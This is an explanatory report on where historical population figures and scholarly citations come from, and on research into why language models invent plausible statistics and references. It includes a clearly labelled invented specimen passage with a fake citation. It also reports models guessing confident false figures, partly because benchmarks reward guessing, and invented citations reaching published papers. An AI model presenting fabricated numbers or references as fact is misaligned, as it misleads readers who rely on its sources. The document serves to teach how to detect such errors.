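# Fabricated Statistics and Citations in AI-Written History and Demography, and How to Catch Them

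## Where historical population figures come from and how a citation points to its source

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer requests. People use these chatbots to write about history, including the history of population: how long people lived, how many of their infants died, and what share of them married. The answers often include percentages and references, but some of the percentages are not based on any record, and some of the references name works that do not exist or real works that do not contain the claim. To catch these errors, a reader needs to know how historians arrive at a genuine figure and how a genuine reference leads back to it.

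### How historians count past populations

Modern states count people through censuses, which count everyone living in a territory at a particular time, and civil registration, which records each birth, death and marriage as it happens. Both came late; Oeppen (2024), in *What was the size of the English population before the first census*, dates the first census of England and Wales to 1801, the first breakdown by age to 1821 and the start of official registration to 1837.

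For earlier centuries, historians of England depend on parish registers, the books in which Church of England clergy recorded baptisms, marriages and burials. Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered the clergy to keep them in 1538. Orme (2026), discussing John Wintrip's history of the registers in *Book review*, notes that Cromwell laid down no format and that poor supervision led to losses. In 1598 the Church told parishes to use parchment and to send off copies of their entries. In France, a royal ordinance of 1539 obliged priests to register christenings, and the registers passed to the municipalities in 1792, according to the *Glossary* of INED, the French national institute for demographic research.

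The clergy recorded ceremonies rather than the events demographers want to count. Kitson observes in *The nature of parochial registration in England, 1538-1837* that population historians have had to treat baptism and burial as roughly equivalent to birth and death. The match is imperfect because a baby who died before baptism may appear only as a burial, or not at all, and families who worshipped outside the established Church may be missing altogether.

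Historians can turn registers into statistics by adding up the entries. The Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Social Structure, known as Campop, recruited volunteers to count the baptisms, marriages and burials recorded each month in their local registers. Oeppen reports that 404 parishes, about 4 percent of England's 10,000 ancient parishes, passed the group's tests for accuracy and completeness and supplied 3.7 million of these events. The parishes were not a random sample. Large ones were over-represented, and none were in London. The researchers therefore raised the number of births to allow for deaths before baptism, added estimates for London and for Protestants outside the Church of England, and reweighted the sample to correct for the excess of large parishes. They also tested the method on Sweden, which has censuses and deaths by age from 1751. They used only total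 births and deaths, with the 1901 census as a target, and their estimates came satisfactorily close to the earlier censuses, which they had left out of the calculation. The English results are good estimates for the country as a whole rather than direct counts.

Family reconstitution works with named people instead of totals. Researchers link the baptisms, marriages and burials of the same individuals to build a family history. They need these links because the clergy rarely wrote down ages at marriage. Reid (2024) explains in *What age did people marry in the British past?* that researchers have to find a bride in a baptism register to work out her age.

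Alter, Newton and Oeppen (2020), in *Re-introducing the Cambridge Group Family Reconstitutions*, reproduce the form for one such family, from Alcester. William Adams married Mary James on 10 August 1736. Mary was baptised on 3 February 1714, which makes her 22 at marriage. The form has no baptism for William, so his age is unknown. Three daughters were baptised between 1737 and 1753. Twins, James and Elizabeth, were buried four days apart in July 1749, but the form has no baptisms for them, which is the gap that Campop had to allow for in its totals. The form has no burial for either parent. This family can add to a count of infant deaths and to the average age of brides, but it supplies no age for a groom and no age at death for an adult.

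Family reconstitution is slow, loses track of people who moved away, and requires registers with few gaps. Campop's main set of reconstitutions covers 26 parishes and more than 100,000 families between 1540 and 1850. Wrigley and three colleagues published the results as a book in 1997, and Wrigley lists the parishes in the deposited data, from Alcester to Willingham. A town outside that list may have its own local study, but not necessarily.

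### The basic measures

The infant mortality rate is the number of deaths before the first birthday per 1,000 live births. A crude rate is the number of births, deaths or marriages in a year per 1,000 people of all ages. If 60 people die in a year in a town of 2,000, its crude death rate is 30 per 1,000. The Population Reference Bureau's *Glossary of Demographic Terms* defines a crude rate as one for an entire population, so the denominator of a crude marriage rate includes children and married couples as well as people free to marry. For years before the first census, the denominator is an estimate.

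Demographers measure lifelong singleness by the proportion never married, which is the share of people who have never married by about age 50. It was high in Britain, where Campop (2024) puts the share of women still unmarried in their 40s at 15 to 20 percent, a pattern that goes back to the seventeenth century. This measure differs from the share of adults who are single at a given moment, since many of them will marry later. It also can't be found by subtracting the married share from 100 percent, because that would count widows and widowers as never married.

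Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years newborns would live if the death rates of a given period applied throughout their lives. Demographers use the deaths of one year or a few years to work out the risk of dying at each age, then apply those risks to an imaginary group of newborns and average the ages at which its members would die. Life expectancy at a later age is the average number of *further* years that people who have reached that age would live, so a life expectancy of 40 at age ten means death at 50 on average.

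People often mistake a low life expectancy for a typical age at death. Suppose that of 100 newborns, 40 die at an average age of 2 and the other 60 at an average age of 57. Together they live 80 + 3,420 = 3,500 years, so their life expectancy at birth is 35. Yet perhaps nobody died at 35, and most of those who survived childhood lived well beyond it.

In real populations, people died at every age, but early deaths lowered the average in the same way. In *Three score and ten?*, Davenport and Oeppen (2024) follow 1,000 imaginary babies through the death rates of England and Wales in 1841, when life expectancy at birth was 42. Of these babies, 138 die before their first birthday and over a quarter before their fifth. A child who reaches five has an even chance of reaching 60, and nearly 10 percent of the original group reach 80. Davenport and Oeppen put English life expectancy between 1600 and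 1800 at 35 to 40, and the most common age of adult death in that period at around 70.

Adults then did not live as long as adults do now. Our World in Data's *It's not just about child mortality, life expectancy improved at all ages* (2020) uses three centuries of figures for England and Wales to show that life expectancy has risen for people of every age.

### What a citation contains

A citation identifies the work a claim comes from, in enough detail for a reader to find it. For example, the article on the Alcester family is by Alter, Newton and Oeppen and appeared in 2020 in volume 9 of the journal *Historical Life Course Studies*, on pages 24 to 48. Each detail narrows the search, and together they allow a cross-check, because volume 9 of that journal should have an article by those people starting on page 24. A citation to a book includes the publisher instead of the journal, and a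 careful writer adds the page where the claim appears. A citation to a manuscript includes the archive and its reference for the document.

Many citations end with an identifier, a code that points to one publication or record. PubMed numbers identify biomedical papers, ISBNs identify editions of books, and archive references identify documents. The most common identifier for journal articles is the DOI, or digital object identifier. For example, the journal's page for *Re-introducing the Cambridge Group Family Reconstitutions* gives the DOI 10.51964/hlcs9311. The prefix, before the slash, belongs to an organisation that registers DOIs for its publications. The publisher or its service provider chooses the suffix, after the slash. Crossref, one of the agencies that register DOIs, advises publishers in *Constructing your DOIs* to choose suffixes with no readable meaning, so a reader usually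 cannot tell from the code alone which publication it identifies.

Information about a work is stored in a record linked to its DOI. To register a DOI, a publisher submits the work's title, authors, publication date and web address to a registration agency, as Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) explains. Anyone can then enter the DOI in a browser and reach the work's page. An identifier that leads to an existing record is said to resolve. The DOI Foundation's *DOI Name* adds that the code stays the same while the publisher can update the record, so the link can still work after the page moves to a new website.

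A DOI points to a work, but Crossref states explicitly that having one is no sign of the work's value or accuracy. A wrong DOI can also resolve, so the reader still has to compare the record that opens with the reference on the page.

### Writing from memory and writing with retrieval

When a language model writes a reference from memory, it has no catalogue to consult. It generates the author's name, year or DOI piece by piece, as it does the rest of the sentence, using a very large set of numerical settings that reflect patterns in its training text. The reference may be accurate, especially for a famous work. When the model has retained too little about a work, it tends to produce plausible details instead, a tendency that *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces to how developers train and reward these systems.

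In retrieval, the program searches for documents while answering and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. The model can then copy a title and a DOI from a real page, but it still generates the sentence that cites the page, and it can misreport the page or mix in details from memory. A reader who sees only the finished text often cannot tell whether a given number came from a retrieved page or from the model's memory.

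### Four kinds of error

The errors fall into four kinds, and each needs a different check. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated figure | A model generated the number to fit the context, and no record or study lies behind it | An infant mortality rate of 187 for a parish whose registers have all perished |
| Fabricated citation | The work does not exist | An article with made-up authors and a made-up title in a real journal |
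| Corrupted citation | The work exists, but one or more details of the reference are wrong | The article by Alter and colleagues with the year 2017 in place of 2020 |
| Unsupported citation | The work exists but does not contain the claim | The same article as the source for a death rate in medieval Florence |

Whether a figure is fabricated depends on where it came from, not on its value. If a model guesses that life expectancy in England in 1700 was 37, the figure is fabricated even though it falls within Campop's range.

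Researchers who study false references make a similar distinction between invented works and damaged references, though they usually call both "hallucinations", a common term for false AI output. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year, journal or DOI. *CiteCheck* (2026) uses the distinction to create test cases. A "minor" hallucination keeps the title mostly intact but changes other details, while a "major" one changes the title, authors, year and identifier together to describe a believable paper that nobody wrote. Cases in between are harder to classify, so *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses a graded scale, with "near misses" of real publications towards one end and outright fabrications at the other.

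A claim can be true even if the reference beside it is bad. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats inventing a citation as a failure whether or not the underlying claim is true. A fabricated figure can also have a flawless reference to a real article, in which case the citation is unsupported.

### A specimen passage

The town, figures, authors and journal in the following example passage are all invented. The DOI has the prefix 10.5555, which Crossref uses for testing, according to its *DOI-like strings and fake DOIs*. A made-up DOI with an ordinary prefix might have belonged to a real article.

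> Between 1650 and 1700 the town, a market centre of modest size, had an infant mortality rate of 200 per 1,000 live births. Life expectancy at birth was 35 years, and children who reached the age of one could expect to live a further 36 years. The town had equal numbers of adult men and adult women; 70% of the men and 50% of the women were married. The 20 families in the study had a mean of 2.37 children.
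>
> Harwick, J. and Tolland, M. (1987), "Marriage and mortality in an English market town, 1650–1700", *Journal of Provincial Demography*, 14(2), 211–238. DOI: 10.5555/jpd.1987.0142

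## Why language models produce plausible but false figures

A language model can write a death rate for a town without having any record of the town. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to answer requests, and developers often use this stage to reduce false statements as well.

To write, a trained model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the sentence and repeats. Suppose the sentence so far is "In 1690 the town's crude death rate was". If the training text usually puts such rates between 25 and 40 per 1,000, numbers in that range will get most of the probability, and 3 or 300 will get very little. If the model has retained the town's real rate, it may give that number far more probability than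 nearby ones. If it has retained nothing about the town, many numbers in the range will look about equally likely, and the software may still pick one.

### Facts with no pattern to learn

Some false figures come from errors in the training text, which a model can repeat. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a base model would make false statements even if its training text contained no errors. Their argument starts with an easier task than writing, which is telling valid statements from invalid ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors. Anyone can use a language model to sort the pile, by accepting each statement to which the model gives a probability above a fixed cut-off and rejecting the others. A model that sorts badly will also write badly, because it gives too much probability to false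 statements or too little to true ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

The term in brackets is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, and the calibration gap is small when the model's probabilities are, on the whole, neither too high nor too low.

How well a model can sort true statements from false ones depends on the kind of statement. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. The average age at which women married in a particular parish follows no such pattern, so a model that has not seen the figure in training cannot tell whether 24.8 or 25.3 is right. If it sorts no better than chance, its sorting error rate is 50 percent. Its error rate when writing such figures is about twice that, so nearly every age it writes for that parish will be wrong.

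The overall error rate then depends on how many questions concern parishes that the training text never mentioned. Nobody can count those questions directly, but a method dating back to the mathematician Alan Turing estimates their share from how many facts appear in the text exactly once. A reader who keeps coming across new parishes probably has many more still to find.

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements, each giving women's average age at marriage in one parish. Of these, 8,000 concern 400 well-studied parishes, mentioned 20 times each. The other 2,000 concern parishes mentioned only once. The once-seen share is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20 percent. The theorem uses this share of statements rather than the share of parishes that appear once, which is 2,000 of 2,400, or 83 percent. By Turing's method, about 20 percent of further questions of the same kind will concern a parish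 that the text never mentioned. The base model will usually give an age for these too, because the text it imitates almost always gives one, and the age will nearly always be wrong. Its error rate should therefore be at least about 20 percent.

### What the theorem assumes

The exact result subtracts some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

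Here N is the number of training examples, and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If average ages run from 20.0 to 30.0 in steps of 0.1, each question has 101 possible answers, of which 100 are wrong, so 2/W is 0.02. With 10,000 examples, the term containing N is about 0.90, far larger than the once-seen share of 0.20, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. With 100 million examples, that term shrinks to about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 16.5 percent minus the calibration gap.

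England had only about 10,000 ancient parishes, so training text is unlikely to contain 100 million statements of their marriage ages. The guarantee suits very large collections, such as all the isolated facts in a model's training text. For marriage ages alone, the 20 percent figure is an estimate.

The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. But real marriage ages cluster, and a parish may resemble its neighbours, so a model can learn roughly where the answer should lie. This improves its chance of being right, especially if it rounds to whole years. It also makes its wrong answers harder to notice, because they look like the true figures for other parishes.

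Another assumption is that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when this is false. It probably is false for local history, since someone writing about a small parish asks about it far more often than the training text mentions it.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, at a single cut-off, which pretraining tends to produce. Post-training can change a model's calibration. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

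The theorem therefore does not make false figures inevitable in a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never invent a death rate, though its replies would not read much like ordinary text.

The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear often in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which didn't cover questions or "I don't know" answers. They found no statistical reason for a model to get often-repeated facts wrong, although it might for other reasons, such as limited capacity. A model should therefore be more reliable on national life expectancy in 1841 than on the life expectancy of one parish, because more pages give the national figure. *Predictable Confabulations*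 (2026) also links factual recall to topic frequency and model size.

### Why models answer instead of declining

Post-training could teach a model to output "I don't know" when it has no figure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of giving a town's death rate correctly. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 50 points and produce about 950 false figures, while one that always declines will score zero and produce none. The guessing model ranks higher, so developers who want a high rank have a reason to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give that response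 some credit, but possibly less than it would give an answer rated fair despite containing false statements.

They propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident, and take away 9 points for each mistake. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right would then score 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 9 = −8.5 points on average, so declining, which scores 0, would be better. At 90 percent confidence, guessing would also average 0.

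The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that the scores reward guessing. To show that the scores cause guessing, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under the two grading rules and compare them, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. They do give an example of a model guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Some later models do better. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5.

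### Why the number looks right

DeepSeek-V3's three answers were all real calendar dates in the requested format. A model can produce a believable death rate in the same way, because it has learned what death rates look like in other towns. The specimen town's life expectancy of 35, for example, falls within Davenport and Oeppen's range for England, so checking it against that range would not catch it.

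A model with no figure for a small market town may draw on figures for better-known places, such as London or England as a whole, because its training text mentions them far more often. This is an inference from how models work, with some indirect support. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models' estimates of people's life satisfaction with the answers those people gave in surveys. In the survey answers, after adjusting for income, health, education and employment, country effects ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. All four models substantially understated these differences, even though the researchers had told them each person's country. If models treat death rates in the same way, the rates they invent for a crowded port and a healthy upland village will be too similar.

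Some evidence also suggests that a model's expectations from one period can affect its figures for another. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, gave six models German descriptions of the weather from 1500 to 2000 and asked them to rate the temperature from −3 to +3. Compared with climate historians' ratings, the models' ratings were too cold before 1800 and too warm afterwards, drifting by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. The drift barely changed when Creanga and Dinu removed explicit dates from the texts and reran four of the models. They conclude that the models were applying present-day expectations to the past.

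That conclusion is plausible but not secure. The old spelling stayed in the texts and could have revealed their age, and the drift accounted for only about 1 to 5 percent of the variation in the errors. The models also had a description to work from, so the experiment tested how they read a source rather than what they remembered. Neither of these studies traces a false number to the place or period it came from.

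Published rates often have a decimal place because real counts rarely give round rates: 61 burials in a town of 2,150 people make 28.4 per 1,000. A model can produce false precision by imitating the decimal without having the number of burials or the population. Grading may also encourage this. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". A test that accepts only the exact figure gives no credit for "probably between 25 and 35", even if the evidence supports nothing narrower.

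### How well models recall population figures

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested how well 20 models released in 2023 recall published statistics. Each model answered 2,225 questions about 11 national statistics from the World Bank, including population and maternal mortality, for about 200 countries. The study defined error as the gap between the answer and the true value, divided by the larger of the two. An answer of 20 when the true value is 40 has an error of 0.5.

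The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. Even the best model had an average error of 0.19, which means many answers were not close to the truth. One answer was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten, which can happen when a model gets the digits right but misplaces the decimal point.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested two things that might reassure a reader, a named source and consistent answers. In 650 answers the models mentioned the World Bank, although the researchers had asked for the number alone. The average error in these answers was 0.465, and answers with such references were no more accurate than those without. The researchers also asked each question five times and checked whether answers that varied more were less accurate. For population they usually were, with a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. For maternal mortality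 the correlation was only 0.16, so getting a similar figure each time is little evidence that it is right.

Newer models are far more accurate about some countries than about others. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested eight models in five languages on 100 questions about national population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, answered 66 to 79 percent of the British and American questions correctly, but only 28 or 29 percent of the Nigerian ones. No model passed 31 percent on the Nigerian questions in any language.

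The gap is much smaller for other kinds of knowledge. Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 a larger set of English questions about all 54 African countries. It answered 96 percent of the culture questions and 98 percent of the politics questions correctly, but only 26 percent of the statistics questions. A user who tested it on capitals and presidents would overestimate its accuracy on death rates.

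These scores do not give the share of false figures, because the grader counted refusals as wrong, as most tests do, and some of the failures may be refusals. The questions came from a small number of publications. A single survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so a model that had memorised the report's tables would have done very well.

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models miss these statistics because they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mainly prose. They have not tested this, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) found in *ListQA* that models also struggle to recall facts from tables on ordinary web pages. They asked 34 models for lists of facts from Wikipedia tables, mostly about subjects such as sport and film. Without extended reasoning, the best model scored below 37 percent on a measure that penalises both missing and invented items.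 Every model scored much higher when given the Wikipedia page, which suggests that the main difficulty was remembering the facts. Historical demographers also publish many of their results in tables, so the same difficulty may affect parish figures.

Smaller places are a closer comparison with a historical town. In *LocalBench*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2025) asked models about counties in the United States. The numerical questions covered statistics such as median household income, taken from the census and other official sources, for 180 counties divided equally between urban, suburban and rural. An answer counted as correct if it was within 2 percent of the official value. The table gives some of the results without web search.

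| Model | Questions it answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 12.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the models that Gao and colleagues tested without search, yet it answered every question and got 87 percent of them wrong. GPT-4o declined most of the questions, while GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, declined none. The two would rank level on accuracy, although GPT-4.1 gave far more false figures. Kalai and colleagues would expect this pattern, though Gao and colleagues leave open whether changes in post-training or in the training data caused it. With web search, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to only 15.5 percent, so a model that looks things up can still give a wrong figure.

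The 2 percent margin is strict. A guess of 31 would fail if the true rate were 30, though a historian might consider it close. The paper's example question asks for a county's median household income without giving a year, so a correct figure for a different year could easily miss the margin. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Tests of historical knowledge

The tests above cover recent statistics, but the best-known test of expert historical knowledge doesn't require models to give any statistics. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) made multiple-choice questions from part of the Seshat Global History Databank, which records what scholars know about past societies. The part they used has 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies, most of them from before the Industrial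 Revolution.

Each question asks whether a society had a certain feature, such as writing. The four possible answers are present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means that scholars rely on indirect evidence. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of seven models, reached a balanced accuracy of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the scores for the different answers, so a model cannot do well just by choosing the most common one.

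The 46 percent partly measures whether a model can judge how strong the evidence is. A model that answers "present" when the databank has "inferred present" gets no credit, even though it is right about the society. This distinction matters in population history, where many figures are estimates. Hauser and colleagues note that scholars' estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million. A model that gives one number from that range as plain fact leaves out the disagreement.

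*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including more recent ones, on the history of China's imperial examinations and found that even the best struggled with complex research questions. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review, found that dedicated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lacked systematic testing on historical tasks.

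None of these tests covers historical birth, death or marriage rates, so they don't measure how often models get them wrong. The closest results suggest that models would often give false rates for a small town. Models did badly on official statistics for American counties, and most of those figures are probably easier to find online than a death rate from a parish register. The answers may be much better for England as a whole, or for a parish that many historians have written about.

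## How language models put together false citations

A language model has learned what references look like, so it can write a believable one, just as it can write a believable death rate. But a reference can go wrong in more ways, because its authors, title, journal, year and identifier must all be right and belong to the same work.

### How a model fills in each field

Suppose someone asks a model without retrieval for an article on marriage in a small market town, and the model has retained no such article. It still writes a reference, and each field it fills in changes the probabilities for the next. The author field is likely to contain common surnames or the names of well-known demographers. The title will probably repeat words from the request, since real titles describe their subjects. The journal is often real, because each subject has a limited number of journals and they appear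 repeatedly in the training text. The year will probably be one when this kind of research was being published, and the volume and page numbers will look normal for a journal.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured how often language models get each part of a citation wrong. They asked nine fairly small models for references on 50 computer science topics, without search, and checked the 108,000 results against the web and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. When the researchers asked for 15 references at a time, the most accurate model got the year right in 41 percent of them, the title in 40 percent, the journal or conference in 39 percent and the authors in 13 percent. Overall, 8 percent passed as correct. All nine models got the authors wrong most often. One reason may be that an author list contains several names, any of which can be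 wrong, while the request already suggests much of the title.

The first two references in each list were the most accurate, perhaps because models tend to start with the works they recall best. The citation style had no measurable effect on accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple detectors on the internal activity of the most accurate model. A detector trained on wrong titles spotted other wrong titles well, but did little better than chance on wrong authors or years. Errors in different parts of a citation therefore seem to arise in different ways, which may help explain why a correct title can appear beside the wrong authors.

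DOIs are hard to guess because many have no readable meaning. In an experiment in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to reconstruct 50 publication records. It left out 38 of the DOIs and got the other 12 wrong, though it usually gave the correct year. Some models can recall DOIs. The most accurate of the nine in Chen and colleagues' test got 54 percent right, and none of the others passed 30 percent.

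In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) found that invented references in scientific papers disproportionately credit men and already prominent scholars. The engineer M.Z. Naser audited ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* and found that false references listed an average of 1.81 authors, compared with 2.07 for real ones. He also found that 5 percent of false references used "et al.", compared with 22 percent of real ones.

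### Three false citations taken apart

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 false citations that GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One credits an article about avatars in virtual environments to John Smith and Jane Doe, both standard placeholder names in English. It places the article in volume 32 of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, with an issue number, a page range and a DOI. The journal is real, but that volume contains no such article and the DOI is false. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes another NeurIPS paper that cites a similar invented work by "Alex Brown and James Wilson".

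Other fabricated citations combine details from real works. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examined one that a model had generated for a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The titles of their real papers share words with the false one. The volume number is plausible for 2022, and the page range is plausible for the volume. The DOI begins like the journal's real DOIs but does not resolve.

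Ansari's set also includes a corrupted citation to a real paper about MuSR, a reasoning test for language models. The title is correct, but the reference omits two of the authors, adds someone who did not write the paper, and lists the conference as EMNLP 2023 instead of ICLR 2024. Searching for the title brings up the real paper, so a reader would notice the errors only by comparing the other details.

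Some corrupted citations don't come from language models. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for the paper "AugMix" in 16 conference papers. They traced it to a website's citation button, which gave the wrong title to anyone who clicked it.

Ansari sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault:

| Main fault | Citations |
|---|---|
| Wholly invented work | 66 |
| Mixture of real and false details | 27 |
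| Valid identifier belonging to a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholder, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Plausible but non-existent title, possibly credited to a real researcher | 1 |

Ansari gave each citation both a primary and a secondary category of fault. This guaranteed what Ansari reports as a critical finding, that every citation had more than one kind of fault. The categories also overlap, since an invented article on AI will nearly always have a plausible title, and one person did all the sorting. The secondary categories do show that mismatched identifiers were common, as another 29 citations had this as a secondary fault.

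A language model may learn a citation to a wholly invented work from an existing paper. One of the 66, a supposed 2022 conference paper on depth estimation, also appears in the references of an early version of another preprint. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from that preprint and repeated it. Two groups of researchers may also have used similar models that produced the same false reference.

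### Model size and the amount written on a topic

A model's size and the amount of published work on a topic help predict how well the model recalls references. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, without search. The topics ranged from very broad, such as health, to narrow, such as preventing pupils from dropping out of rural schools. The models produced 8,913 references, and software scored each one against catalogues.

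The title and the identifier each carry 25 percent of the score, the authors 20 percent, and the year and the journal 15 percent each. A matching field adds its weight to the score, a contradicted field subtracts it, and a missing field is left out of the calculation. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier scores (25 + 20 + 15 − 15) ÷ 75 = 0.60. The researchers multiplied this score by 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how relevant the reference was to the topic. The result, which they call quality, runs from 0 to 1. An average quality of 0.60 therefore does not mean that 60 percent of the references were real.

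They then fitted a curve to the results of 16 models whose sizes are public:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters, the numerical settings that a model learns in training. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a rough guide to how often the topic appears in training text. Multiplying P or S by ten adds 1 to its logarithm. The formula gives a logistic curve, so quality stays near 0 when z is far below zero, reaches 0.5 when z is zero, and levels off towards 1 as z rises further.

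The paper describes P as the parameter count, but the formula works only if P is in billions. With P as a plain count, the formula would give even the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, a quality of almost 1 on every topic. That model's actual average was 0.08.

The table works out the prediction for a model with 405 billion parameters.

| | Climate change (1,222,665 works) | Dropout prevention in rural schools (32 works) |
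|---|---|---|
| 1.48 × log₁₀ P | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| 0.46 × log₁₀ S | 2.80 | 0.69 |
| Constant | −5.19 | −5.19 |
| z | 1.47 | −0.64 |
| Predicted quality | 0.81 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in model size raises z more than a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic does. But literatures vary in size far more than models do. For example, there are about 38,000 times as many works on climate change as on rural dropout prevention.

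The curve accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in quality, so it gives only a rough prediction for one model on one topic. Training also matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both have eight billion parameters, but their average quality scores were 0.32 and 0.05, respectively.

The smallest models mostly filled in templates. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the software could verify only 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

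Larger models cited more real works, including less famous ones. The software fully verified 30 percent of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 63 percent from the 70-billion version and 72 percent from the 405-billion version. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42 to 18 to 13 percent. The rest were partly verified, and many of these referred to real papers but had corrupted details. The median real work cited by the 8-billion version had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version.

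DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average quality score, 0.85, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.81 and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, both at 0.76. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the narrower topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are at least 20 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion.

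The comparison between those two topics is weak evidence by itself, because it rests on about ten references for each and a low score can also come from real papers that are only loosely relevant. Across all 24 topics, the quality of DeepSeek V4 Pro's references had almost no correlation with the size of the literature, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the model's high scores on nearly every topic. The evidence across models is stronger, since quality tended to rise with the size of the literature for 37 of the 38 models.

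The researchers did not test whether the curve applies to other facts, including numbers, so the curve cannot predict how often a model will give the right death rate. They also had no access to the models' training text. Recall was better on topics with larger literatures, but the study cannot prove that more training text on a topic caused the improvement. All the topics and references were in English, and the researchers used essentially one prompt. Smith co-founded the company whose software did the scoring, although the other four authors tested the software's accuracy.

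### Two large comparisons of models

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science. They collected 331,809 references and counted a reference as false if they found no work with a closely matching title. By this measure, half were false. The rate was 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 51 percent for GPT-5 and 95 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

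The models also gave false references more often in some subjects than in others, averaging 29 percent of the time in computational linguistics and 80 percent in digital libraries. References with recent dates were the least reliable. Of those dated 2000, 28 percent were false, compared with 99 percent of those dated 2025. The companies released these models between December 2024 and September 2025, so the training text must have included little or nothing from 2025.

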